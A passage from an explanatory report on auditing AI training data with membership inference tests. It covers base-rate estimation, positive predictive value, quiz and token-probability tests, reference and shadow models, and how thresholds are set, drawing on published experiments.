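The EU summaries do little to fill this gap. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of them mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found no information in Anthropic's summary about which domains it had scraped.

### From a web crawl to the training data

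A publisher can search Common Crawl for its own articles, which is probably the most concrete evidence an outsider can get. But Common Crawl releases new versions periodically, and an article in one version may be missing from another. According to the AI Accountability Lab, most developers don't disclose which versions they used.

Even if the publisher finds an article in the right version, the developer may have removed it before training. OpenAI filters public datasets for quality and safety, removes duplicates, takes steps to apply website owners' opt-outs, and consults a US government list of piracy markets when deciding which sites to exclude. A developer that finds the same news story on 20 sites may keep only one copy, so the publisher's own page could be gone while its text is still in the training data. The auditor therefore has to decide whether a "record" means a page or a text,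 and count members the same way throughout.

An article missing from Common Crawl may still be a member, because developers run their own crawlers and obtain private datasets, and other sites may carry the text. A paywall doesn't rule out membership either. OpenAI did not design its crawler to get around paywalls, but the AI Accountability Lab cites a report in The Atlantic that Common Crawl ignored them.

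The publisher can put these possibilities into a rough calculation. Let c be the share of its articles found in the crawl, s the share of those that ended up in the training data, and r the share of the remaining articles that got there some other way. Then:

π = c·s + (1−c)·r

Suppose the publisher finds 60% of its articles in the crawl. It estimates that between 10% and 50% of those survived filtering, and that between 0% and 5% of the others got into the training data by another route. The base rate is then between 6% and 32%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the filtering estimate, so more evidence about filtering would narrow the range most.

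### Estimating the base rate from the flags

The publisher also knows what share of its articles the test flagged. Those flags are a mixture of true and false ones:

flag rate = π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR

Solving for the base rate gives:

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the publisher's first example, the flag rate was 9.13%, the TPR 31% and the FPR 6.7%. The formula gives (9.13 − 6.7) / (31 − 6.7) = 10%, the correct base rate.

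Estimating the base rate from the share of records flagged works much less well when members are rare and the test is weak. Suppose the true base rate is 1% and the TPR is 3.8%. The auditor believes the FPR is 1.00%, but on this pool it is actually 1.05%. The test flags 1.0775% of the records, so the auditor calculates (1.0775 − 1.00) / (3.8 − 1.00), or about 2.8%. An FPR error of 0.05 percentage points has made the estimate almost three times the true base rate. If the true FPR were 0.95%, the estimate would be −0.8%, which is impossible.

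The mistake also inflates the PPV, because the auditor treats the extra false flags as evidence of extra members. Using a base rate of 2.8% and an FPR of 1.00%, the auditor would report that 9.8% of flags are right, when the true figure is 3.5%.

To keep this kind of error in the base rate below half a percentage point, the auditor would have to know the FPR to within about 0.014 points. Measuring it that precisely, with 95% confidence, would take about 1.9 million known non-members. Even if the auditor knew the FPR exactly, chance variation in a pool of 100,000 records would give the estimate a standard error of about 1.2 points, assuming independent flags, so a true base rate of 1% would be hard to distinguish from zero.

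The estimator is therefore more useful when the test is strong or members are common in the pool. If the publisher's FPR were one-twentieth higher than it thought, its estimate would be 11.2% instead of 10%, which is close enough for most purposes.

### Recent methods for estimating the share used

*How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to machine-learning models. The method trains at least one reference model on a random half of the dataset, counts its true and false flags, and uses the two rates to correct the flags on the target model. Tong and colleagues tested it mainly on image classifiers, varying the share of the dataset used in training from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. The average error was below 10 percentage points at every share. That is accurate enough to tell whether a developer used a tenth of a dataset or half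 of it, but far too coarse for a base rate of 1%. They argue that no method can guarantee a small error relative to the share itself.

Their method also needs knowledge of how the developer trained the target, which an outsider usually doesn't have. And its estimate is too high if the developer was more likely to choose records that are easier to detect, because the members then have a higher TPR than the auditor measured on the average record. This could easily happen with web text, since developers select for quality. Tong and colleagues suggest correcting each group of similar records separately.

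The estimator in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) uses average scores instead of flags. If known non-members average μ₀, known members average μ₁ and the candidate pool averages μ, then:

π = (μ − μ₀) / (μ₁ − μ₀)

If every score is 1 for a flag or 0 for no flag, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula again. The known members could come from a public dataset the developer is known to have used, or from texts the model can repeat word for word. Using repeated texts seems risky, because texts that a model has memorized probably score much higher than ordinary members. Suppose the average score is 0 for non-members, 0.2 for ordinary members and 0.06 for the pool. The correct share of members in the pool is 30%, but if the auditor uses memorized texts with an average score of 0.6, the estimate is 10%.

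Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, try to avoid the need for known records when auditing image generators. They use a different kind of generator to make an altered version of each image the auditor wants to test, and treat the altered images as non-members. They then compare the two sets' membership scores to estimate what share of the originals the developer used. For 1,000 images, the method takes about 42 minutes of computing time on one target, while a single shadow model would take more than 1,500 hours.

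Synthetic images differ from real ones in ways unrelated to membership, and Łapacz and colleagues found that this made estimates of small shares too high. To give both sets similar artifacts, they passed the original images through part of the same generator, with mixed results. The best of four estimators for each model had an average error of 5.8 percentage points on one model and 21.9 on another, where the remedy made all four estimators less accurate. Testing 2,000 images instead of 1,000 usually made little difference, so much of the error is probably bias that a larger pool would not remove.

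### What to report when the base rate is unknown

Jebreel and Sánchez advise considering several plausible base rates when the true one is unknown. The auditor can then report the PPV at each. A break-even base rate is also useful. This is the base rate above which a flag is more likely right than wrong:

break-even π = FPR / (TPR + FPR) = 1 / (1 + LR+)

| LR+ | PPV at a base rate of 1% | PPV at 10% | PPV at 50% | Break-even base rate |
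|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.8 | 3.7% | 30% | 79% | 21% |
| 4.6 | 4.5% | 34% | 82% | 18% |
| 29.4 | 23% | 77% | 97% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% | 99% | 1.0% |

The publisher's base rate is somewhere between 6% and 32%, so with an LR+ of 4.6, the PPV is between 23% and 69%. The break-even base rate of 18% is inside the publisher's range, so the publisher can't tell whether most of its flags are right. With an LR+ of 29.4, the PPV would be between 65% and 93%, so most flags would be right even though the base rate would be just as uncertain.

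"More likely right than wrong" is a low standard for some uses. If an audit needs a PPV of 95%, the odds that a flag is right must be at least 19 to 1, so the base rate must be at least 19/(19 + LR+). That minimum is 39% for a test with an LR+ of 29.4 and 80% for one with an LR+ of 4.6. To meet this standard with the weaker test, a publisher would first have to show that the developer used most of its articles.

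The range of base rates should come from evidence about the pool, such as the crawl search. A range of 0% to 100% would be sure to contain the true rate, but it would be useless because the PPV would also range from 0% to 100%.

### Is a base rate for secret data arbitrary?

Some definite share of the 100,000 articles was in the training data, and the developer may well have the records to work it out. The publisher's estimate of that share is uncertain, and the developer could object that the publisher has no way to count the members and simply picked a number. But if the report left out the base rate, readers would have to supply their own. A break-even figure is useful because the publisher can report it without claiming to know the base rate, and the developer can answer it with evidence that the true share is lower.

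The objection is stronger when it is about the choice of pool. The publisher might want a narrow pool of articles it already suspects, and the developer might want a pool as wide as the whole web. Suppose the developer insists on adding 900,000 articles from sites it never used. The base rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the PPV from 34% to 4.5%. But all the new flags are on the added articles, so the PPV for the publisher's 100,000 articles is still 34%.

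Narrowing the pool raises the PPV only if the smaller pool has a larger share of members, and the publisher's suspicion is not evidence that it does. Each side should have to justify its pool with facts about how the developer collected and filtered its data. If the facts support two pools, the auditor can report the PPV for each.

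## Which tests work on language models, and how often they detect a training record

Once an auditor has a range for the base rate, the PPV depends on the test's LR+. The choice of test depends mainly on what the developer lets outsiders see:

| What the auditor needs | Tests | Who can usually run them |
|---|---|---|
| The model's text replies | Multiple-choice quizzes, repeated next-word sampling | Anyone who can use the model |
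| The probability of every token in the record | Loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++ | Anyone, if the model's parameters are public |
| Those probabilities and one reference model | Reference ratio | Anyone with a suitable reference for such a model |
| Those probabilities and many shadow models | LiRA | Developers, and researchers who work with small models |

Commercial frontier models generally allow only the tests that work from text replies. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes ChatGPT and Claude as showing outsiders text but not token probabilities. Some interfaces have also shown some probabilities. When Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested OpenAI's models for *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), the interface gave the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position in the model's reply.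 These aren't enough for the loss test, which needs the probability of each token in the publisher's article.

A reference model doesn't help an auditor who can't see the target's probabilities, because the auditor has to compare the two models' probabilities. A publisher auditing a closed model can therefore use only quizzes and sampling. If the model has open weights, which anyone can download, the publisher can compute every probability directly.

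### Quizzes and next-word sampling

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can pick out a book's exact wording. For each passage, a language model writes three paraphrases, and the target model chooses the original from the four versions. Models tend to favor certain answer positions, so the auditor asks the question 24 times, once for each order of the options. Guessing would get 25% right. The auditor averages the results over about 34 passages from the book and compares this with the average for books published after the model's training data ended.

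Duarte and colleagues report an average accuracy of about 73% on ChatGPT and Claude 2.1. This is the share of quiz questions that the models answered correctly about older books, mostly bestsellers, that might have been in the training data. Nobody outside the companies could have checked how many of the books the test itself classified correctly, so the 73% doesn't measure that. People also quote bestsellers all over the web, so a model could do well on them without having trained on a full copy.

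Rosenblat and colleagues used the quiz on technical books from O'Reilly Media, whose chief executive is a co-author of the study. They compared books published before GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023 with later ones, using only text behind O'Reilly's paywall. For GPT-4o, the AUC was 0.82 for whole books but 0.64 for single paragraphs of about 120 words. The AUCs for GPT-4o Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo were close to chance. When the researchers shuffled the books' labels at random, only 1.4% of the shuffles gave an AUC of 0.82 or more for GPT-4o.

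This is reasonable evidence that some of the paywalled text was in GPT-4o's training data, but we can learn little from it about a flag on any one book. Only five of the 24 books in the comparison came out after the cutoff, and an auditor can measure the FPR only on those five. One false flag would put the measured FPR at 20%, and even with none, the true FPR could be as high as 45%. With so few books, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.60 to 0.96. O'Reilly had also released draft chapters of two of the five before the cutoff, so part of their text may have been in the training data.

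The AUC also depends on how it is calculated and which model writes the paraphrases. Duarte and colleagues first chose the threshold that best separated the two groups of books, then calculated the AUC from the resulting yes-or-no answers. Rosenblat and colleagues found that this raised the AUC for GPT-4o Mini on paywalled text from 0.56 to 0.66. On one set of paragraphs, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.74 with paraphrases from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.85 with those from Gemma.

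The quiz may also get less useful as models improve, because better models can recognize human writing even when they haven't trained on it. On books published after the cutoff, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the original 31% of the time, GPT-4o Mini 57% and GPT-4o 78%. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that the quiz might no longer distinguish members from non-members at the paragraph level if this rate rises above 96%. Today's frontier models are much more capable than GPT-4o, so an auditor should measure the rate again before relying on the quiz.

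Niu and colleagues try to reconstruct the missing probabilities instead. They give the model the beginning of a text, ask for the next word many times, and count how often the answer matches the real word, with partial credit for words of similar meaning. They repeat this for each word in the text. They also run the test with known members placed before the text, and again with known non-members, because these additions tend to affect members and non-members differently.

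The method was tested on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, using 120 members and 120 non-members. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 42% of members on average, but only 22% for the Claude model. The average gives a positive likelihood ratio of 8.4, so a flag would be right 48% of the time if 10% of the records tested were members.

These figures are probably too optimistic for a real audit. The records came from WikiMIA-25, a newer version of the WikiMIA benchmark. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *OLMo-Detect* that the original WikiMIA took its members from before 2017 and its non-members from after 2023, so a test could score well by detecting a text's age. The threshold also depends on very few records, since 5% of 120 non-members is six.

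Sampling also requires many requests. With ten samples per word and three versions of the context, a 32-word passage takes 960 requests. The publisher would need 96 million requests to test one such passage from each of its 100,000 articles.

### Tests that use token probabilities

An auditor who has the probability of every token can run the loss test, but easy records get a low loss whether or not they are members. Several tests try to correct for this:

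- The zlib test divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with a program called zlib. Repetitive text compresses well, so it gets less credit for being predictable.
- Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, for example the lowest 20%. A text that the model hasn't trained on usually contains a few very unexpected words, and training tends to make them less unexpected.
- Min-K%++ also adjusts each token for the mean and spread of the log probabilities that the model gave to all the tokens that could have come next.

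Researchers are still adding variations. *Gap-K%* (2026) measures how much less probable the actual token is than the model's top choice, and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) corrects for how uncertain the model was at each position.

Shi and colleagues compared 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. They also searched the training data to make sure that the non-members shared little text with it. Zlib, one of the simplest tests, had the best average AUC, 0.68.

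Even that average is too high for most ordinary web text. The zlib test had an AUC of 0.59 on data from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Its AUC was 0.78 on data from mid-training, a shorter, later stage that uses more selective data. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of data, not the stage, because curated math problems were much easier to detect than anything else. An auditor checking for a math benchmark may therefore do better than a publisher looking for news articles.

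Three of the 18 tests learn from labelled examples of members and non-members. The best of these also had an AUC of 0.68. These tests did worse when Shi and colleagues applied them to a different type of text than they had learned from, so a test that an auditor trains on a few known members from one source may not work as well on another.

### Reference models and shadow models

An auditor with one reference model can subtract that model's average log probability for a record from the target model's. The difference is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and researchers often call it the reference ratio. Both models assign a high probability to a formulaic stock-market report, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of its predictability.

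The ideal reference is the same model trained on the same data without the record. Outsiders don't have that model, but an earlier one may be a usable substitute. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) suggests choosing one whose training data ended before the text in question was published. This suits a publisher, which knows when its articles came out.

LiRA replaces the single reference with many shadow models. Earlier studies had used LiRA only on small models, or had used weaker tests on large ones, so it was unclear whether the tests caused the poor results on language models. To find out, Hayes and colleagues trained models based on GPT-2's design, with 10 million to one billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web text. They used 128 shadow models for most of their attacks, since doubling to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

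They gave larger models proportionately more data and trained each model for one pass over its data, as developers commonly do in large training runs. The AUC was always below 0.7:

| Parameters | AUC after one pass |
|---:|---:|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1 billion | 0.553 |

Attack success does not rise or fall steadily with model size. But when Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

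Repeated passes made a larger difference. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. For a model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.573 after the first of ten passes to 0.797 after the last. But at very low FPRs, the TPR was lower after later passes than after earlier ones. So an auditor who needs a very low FPR might not benefit from repeated passes, even though they raise the AUC.

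The highest scores were not very reliable either. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 records with the highest LiRA scores for a 140-million-parameter model, from a pool in which half the records were members. Of the 1,000, 713 were members, an LR+ of about 2.5. At a base rate of 10%, only 22% of flags at that threshold would be right. Training with the data in a different order could also change whether LiRA judged a record to be a member.

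*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) suggests why LiRA does worse on language models than on image classifiers. LiRA can use differences in both the mean and the width of its "with" and "without" curves. In image classifiers, training on a record often makes the model's score for it much less variable, so the "with" curve is narrower. Dodd and colleagues found that the two curves had nearly the same width on GPT-2 models, which leaves LiRA only a small shift in the mean to use.

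Researchers suggest two reasons why membership is hard to detect. A large text collection contains many near-duplicates, so adding one more record doesn't change much. The loss is also an average over many tokens, most of which carry no information about membership.

Dodd and colleagues also propose a shortcut for developers who audit their own models, which is to predict LiRA's TPR from the AUC of the plain loss test. Across five sizes of GPT-2 model, the predictions at an FPR of 0.1% had a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. They may be accurate enough to compare training methods, but they are too imprecise for calculating a PPV, because at that FPR an error of 1.8 points in the TPR changes the LR+ by 18.

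### Changing the training data by coin flip

In October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reported an experiment that avoids many of the problems with comparing members and non-members after training. They started from OLMo 2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, as it was after pretraining on four trillion tokens. Then they repeated AI2's official mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens, with a small change to the data:

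1. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly research papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The two documents in a pair were of the same type and had about the same length and difficulty for the model.
2. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document went into the training data and which stayed out.
3. They replaced parts of the official data with the chosen documents and kept everything else in the same order. The inserted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens.
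4. As a control, they used the model that AI2 had already released from the same starting point, with the same data order but without the inserted documents.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model trained on the chosen document only once. Banaei and colleagues had removed any of these documents that shared a passage of 40 words or more with the earlier training data.

On average, training on a document raised its log probability by 0.0221 per token more than its partner's. An increase of that size would raise a token's probability from 10% to about 10.2%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

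Comparing documents within pairs doesn't help someone who has only one document and must judge it by a threshold that applies to all documents. The documents left out of training also became more predictable, because the model had trained on similar ones. The standard deviation of this change was 0.0286, more than the average effect of membership. A threshold high enough to exclude 99% of the non-members therefore excluded nearly all of the members too.

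The next table gives results at an FPR of 1%. "Surprise" is the best test that used no reference. It compares each token's log probability with the average log probability under the model's own predictions for that position. The "earlier checkpoint" is the model before mid-training, and the "retrained model" is another official AI2 run on the same data in a different order. Banaei and colleagues calculated the PPVs for the ratio with the control run, and the other PPVs follow from the same formula.

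| Test and reference | AUC | TPR | PPV at a base rate of 0.2% | PPV at 5% | PPV at 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss, no reference | 0.519 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 7% | 58% |
| Surprise, no reference | 0.566 | 1.6% | 0.3% | 8% | 62% |
| Ratio, earlier checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 6% | 57% |
| Ratio, retrained model | 0.745 | 3.7% | 0.7% | 16% | 79% |
| Ratio, control run | 0.767 | 3.8% | 0.8% | 17% | 79% |
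| Standardized ratio, retrained model | 0.725 | 8.1% | 1.6% | 30% | 89% |
| Standardized ratio, control run | 0.778 | 8.8% | 1.7% | 32% | 90% |

The tests without a reference had AUCs from 0.517, for zlib, to 0.566. Banaei and colleagues conclude that these tests mostly measure how difficult a text is. Zlib may have scored lower here than in the study by Shi and colleagues partly because the documents here were matched on difficulty and theirs were not.

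A reference model helps only if it is close enough to the target. Using the earlier checkpoint as the reference raised the loss test's AUC from 0.519 to 0.603 but didn't improve its TPR. The retrained model did almost as well as the control run. This is encouraging for an auditor who can retrain the target, but the retrained model was trained on exactly the right data, which an outsider would have to reconstruct.

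The standardized ratio divides a document's ratio by an estimate of its random variation from token to token, so a small gain spread evenly over many tokens counts for more than one that comes from a few erratic tokens. Standardizing the ratio more than doubled the TPR but barely changed the AUC. Combining the plain ratio with Min-K% raised the AUC to 0.816 but the TPR only to 5.0%.

Tests A and B in the earlier comparison of thresholds were the plain and standardized ratios with the control run. Only Test B, the standardized ratio, benefited from a stricter threshold. Banaei and colleagues chose the plain ratio before the experiment and added the standardized one afterwards, so the standardized ratio's advantage needs confirmation on another model.

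A single threshold also misses more members in some types of document than in others. Using a separate threshold for each type detected more members, especially among short Stack Exchange posts, but setting these thresholds requires known non-members of each type.

Longer texts improve detection up to a point. For arXiv papers, Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.587 using only the first 16 tokens and 0.726 using the first 4,096. Using the rest of each paper barely raised the AUC.

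### Copies, forgetting and post-training

Some documents went into the training data several times. The average effect on arXiv papers grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, and detection improved quickly:

| Copies in the training data | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The test therefore began to detect most members between four and eight copies. Even with eight copies, Banaei and colleagues calculate a PPV of only 13% at a base rate of 0.2%, compared with 81% at 5%.

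These PPVs are uncertain because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies. With eight copies, the threshold was the highest score of any non-member. Even if a test flagged none of 100 non-members, its true FPR could still be about 3%, which would lower the PPV at a base rate of 5% from 81% to 58%.

This effect could make a news story that appears on many sites easier to detect, provided the developer doesn't remove the duplicates before training. But the experiment used identical copies, and edited versions might have a weaker effect.

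To study forgetting, Banaei and colleagues measured each document's score at 24 points during mid-training. Documents from the first 4,000 of the 23,852 training steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, while those from after step 20,000 kept 82%. Yet early and late documents were about equally detectable at the end, because the early ones had peaked at 0.084 per token and the late ones at 0.022, which left both at about 0.018. The late peaks were lower because training changed the model less and less as it went on.

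This balance depends on how quickly the developer reduces the size of the changes. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, records from late in training tended to be easier to detect. An auditor who doesn't know the training schedule can't assume that an old article is easier or harder to detect than a recent one.

After pretraining and mid-training, developers usually put a model through post-training, which trains it to follow instructions and solve problems. Banaei and colleagues applied the full official post-training recipe to both their model and the control, and 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% rose slightly, from 3.8% to 4.7%.

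Post-training did change which documents stood out. The effect on each pair before post-training had a correlation of only 0.32 with the effect afterward. Audits of the same model before and after post-training could therefore have similar error rates but flag quite different documents. Banaei and colleagues also scored the finished model on plain text without the usual chat format, which a commercial chat service may not allow.

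### From one billion parameters to a frontier model

The OLMo 2 experiment is strong evidence about one model, because membership was assigned to documents at random. But it doesn't give a TPR that a publisher can apply to a frontier model, which is much larger and has a different training history.

Training records could be easier to detect in larger models. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, zlib's average AUC rose from 0.63 on the model with one billion parameters to 0.72 on the one with 32 billion. On pretraining data alone, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.61. Scores across all the tests mostly stopped improving after 13 billion parameters. Developers tend to train larger models on more data, and Hayes and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when training data grew with the model.

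The documents went in during the last 50 billion tokens before post-training, which probably helped the auditor in one respect. Most of a frontier model's data comes from a pretraining stage of trillions of tokens, and the effect of an article seen early in that stage has much more time to fade. But the model may also change more in response to each record early in pretraining, so the net effect of timing is hard to predict.

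Copies may matter more than either size or timing. If a frontier developer trained on a reliable news source several times, detection could be much better than the single-copy results suggest. Developers rarely disclose this, so a publisher that gets access to training records should ask how often the model trained on each article as well as whether it did.

For an outsider, the most useful result is that the standardized ratio missed 91% of members that appeared once, at an FPR of 1%, even though it had a nearly perfect reference in the control run, which differed from the target in almost nothing except the inserted documents. Banaei and colleagues caution that this isn't a theoretical limit, since they didn't try tests that use the model's internal activations or ask it additional questions. But anyone who reports a much higher TPR for single-copy documents on a closed model, without a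 reference, should explain the source of the improvement.

Until comparable experiments are done on larger models, the publisher can use these results to estimate what its audit might achieve. Its base rate is between 6% and 32%. With an LR+ of 1.6, the best result without a reference, between 9% and 43% of its flags would be right. An LR+ of 8.8 would raise that to between 36% and 81%, but the publisher would need the target's token probabilities and a reference almost identical to the target.

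## Setting the threshold on shadow models, and the false positive rate that results

Banaei and colleagues could set their threshold for an FPR of 1% because they knew which documents they had left out of the training data. A publisher doesn't know which of its own articles were left out, so it has to choose a threshold some other way, and that threshold may not give the FPR it intended. The rate an auditor aims for is the nominal FPR. The rate the threshold gives on the target model and the actual candidate pool is the achieved FPR, which is the one to use in Bayes' rule.

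Ye and colleagues point out that several earlier studies tried every possible threshold on the target model and reported the true and false positive rates at each one. A real attacker has to pick one threshold without seeing those results.

### Practising on a copy of the target

An auditor who knows how the developer trained the target can set the threshold on a shadow model, which is a model the auditor trains in the same way. Jayaraman and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in 2020 that works with any test that compares a score with a threshold. The auditor draws a new training set of the same size from the same kind of data, trains the shadow model on it, and scores some members and non-members of this set in the proportions expected in the candidate pool. The auditor then chooses the threshold that flags the most members without exceeding the chosen FPR.

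Sometimes no threshold gives a low enough false positive rate (FPR). In the experiment on purchase records, about 960 of the 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, so the loss test's FPR could not go below about 10%.

The next table gives each test's best PPV on the purchase records and on a set of Reuters news articles. The "combined test", described earlier, adds noise to each record and ignores very low losses, while the "noise test" only adds noise.

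| Test | Purchases, 1 non-member per member | Purchases, 10 per member | News, 1 per member | News, 10 per member |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss | 73.0% | 21.2% | 57.9% | 12.2% |
| Shokri and colleagues' test | 73.4% | 33.1% | 91.7% | 67.3% |
| Noise | 93.4% | 69.7% | 98.8% | 74.3% |
| Combined | 98.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 93.0% |

The loss test's PPV falls just as the formula predicts. A PPV of 73.0% in a balanced pool means an LR+ of 2.7, which gives a PPV of 21% with ten non-members per member. The other tests follow the formula less closely, partly because the procedure picks a new threshold for each base rate.

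The combined test's high PPVs also come from very few flags. In the balanced pool of purchase records, it found only about 0.1% of the members, or ten out of 10,000, so two false flags would give a PPV of 83%. All of these models were also heavily overfitted. On models trained with differential privacy, the best PPV with ten non-members per member was only about 17%.

An auditor can also set a separate threshold for each class of record. In the balanced pools, this raised the loss test's best PPV from 58% to 93% on the news articles but only from 73.0% to 73.4% on the purchases. It lowered the noise test's best PPV on the purchases from 93% to 83%, because individual classes had too few records for a reliable threshold.

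### The median over many shadow models

A single copy may be unusual, so Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues use many in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. Their procedure for LiRA is:

1. Train 256 shadow models, each on about half of the data, so that every record is in the training data of exactly 128 of them.
2. Compute the LiRA scores of the known non-members on each shadow model.
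3. For each shadow model, find the threshold that gives the nominal FPR. With 25,000 non-members and a nominal FPR of 0.1%, 25 non-members score above it.
4. Take the median of these thresholds, so that a few odd models have little influence.
5. Apply the median threshold to the target.

To test the procedure, they used each of the 256 models once as the target and took the median over the other 255. They knew every model's training data, so they could count the true and false flags.

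They compared this with the more common practice of setting the threshold on the target's own labelled records, which an outside auditor doesn't have. This practice also uses the same non-members to set the threshold and to count the false flags, so it counts fewer false flags than it would on new records.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues used four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes; GTSRB, which contains images of German traffic signs; and Purchase-100, which contains shoppers' records. They trained three kinds of model for CIFAR-10. The overfitted models used Carlini and colleagues' recipe. The regularized models had extra protection against overfitting, such as more varied alterations of the training photographs. The transfer-learned models had similar protection and started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

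The overfitted models' average loss was 71 times as high on new photographs as on the training photographs. The ratio was 1.9 for the regularized models and 1.4 for the transfer-learned ones. Protecting the models in these two ways did not lower their accuracy on new photographs, which was 93.6% for the overfitted models, 94.1% for the regularized ones and 97.0% for the transfer-learned ones.

### The rates achieved

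These are the CIFAR-10 results for full LiRA at a nominal FPR of 0.001%. All figures are averages over the 256 targets:

| Model | Threshold set on | TPR | Achieved FPR | PPV at a base rate of 1% | PPV at 10% | PPV at 50% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overfitted | Target | 3.956% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Overfitted | Shadow models | 3.990% | 0.002% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Regularized | Target | 0.248% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
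| Regularized | Shadow models | 0.224% | 0.033% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 98.4% |
| Transfer-learned | Target | 0.065% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transfer-learned | Shadow models | 0.084% | 0.017% | 49.1% | 70.8% | 91.5% |

When thresholds were set on shadow models, the actual false positive rate was twice the nominal rate for the overfitted models, 33 times for the regularized ones and 17 times for the transfer-learned ones. On an average regularized target, the test flagged about 56 of the 25,000 members and eight of the 25,000 non-members. At the nominal rate, it would have flagged 0.25 non-members on average.

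The other datasets show that the FPR doesn't always get much worse when a model generalizes well. The next table uses shadow-model thresholds throughout, and "standard" means a model without the extra protection:

| Dataset and model | TPR | Achieved FPR | PPV at a base rate of 1% | PPV at 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100, standard | 4.670% | 0.003% | 95.2% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, regularized | 0.296% | 0.002% | 70.4% | 93.7% |
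| CIFAR-100, transfer-learned | 0.240% | 0.006% | 64.6% | 89.5% |
| Purchase-100, standard | 0.516% | 0.001% | 89.9% | 98.8% |
| Purchase-100, regularized | 0.019% | 0.001% | 57.7% | 81.1% |
| GTSRB, standard | 0.031% | 0.003% | 59.1% | 71.8% |
| GTSRB, transfer-learned | 0.038% | 0.037% | 26.2% | 32.5% |

On CIFAR-100 and Purchase-100, regularization left the achieved FPR almost unchanged. The PPV fell because the test found far fewer members, about one-sixteenth as many on CIFAR-100.

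### Two ways to average the PPV

The figures for the transfer-learned traffic-sign models look inconsistent. The TPR and FPR are almost equal, so a flag is hardly any evidence of membership and the PPV should be close to the base rate. But at a base rate of 10%, the table gives a PPV of 32.5%.

The reason is that Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues calculated a PPV for each target and then averaged the 256 results. A target with three true flags and no false ones counts as 100%, and it has as much weight in the average as a target with hundreds of false flags. The alternative is to pool the flags from all the targets and ask what share of them are right. The paper doesn't report pooled figures, but they follow from the average TPR and FPR. For the regularized CIFAR-10 models at a base rate of 1%:

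0.01 × 0.224 / (0.01 × 0.224 + 0.99 × 0.033) = 6.4%

| CIFAR-10 model, base rate of 1% | Mean PPV over targets | PPV of pooled flags |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overfitted | 94.7% | 95% |
| Regularized | 66.5% | 6% |
| Transfer-learned | 49.1% | 5% |

The mean of 66.5% isn't typical of a regularized model either. At an average TPR, a target model with no false flags has a PPV of 100%, while one with a single false flag among 25,000 non-members has a PPV of 36%.

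The pooled PPV is low mostly because of one target model. The FPR on the regularized models had a mean of 0.033% and a standard deviation of 0.466%. Because none of the 256 values can be negative, this combination is possible only if one model's FPR was about 7%, which is 7,000 times the nominal rate. That model produced at least three-quarters of the false flags. Without it, the pooled PPV would be roughly 20% to 40%.

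Offline LiRA, the version that needs less compute, did even worse on one regularized target, where the same calculation shows that it flagged about two-thirds of the non-members.

The mean measures how reliable an audit's list is on average, counting every audit equally. The pooled figure is the probability that a flag is right when it could have come from any of the audits. A regulator who receives flags from many audits, without the full lists, should therefore use the pooled figure.

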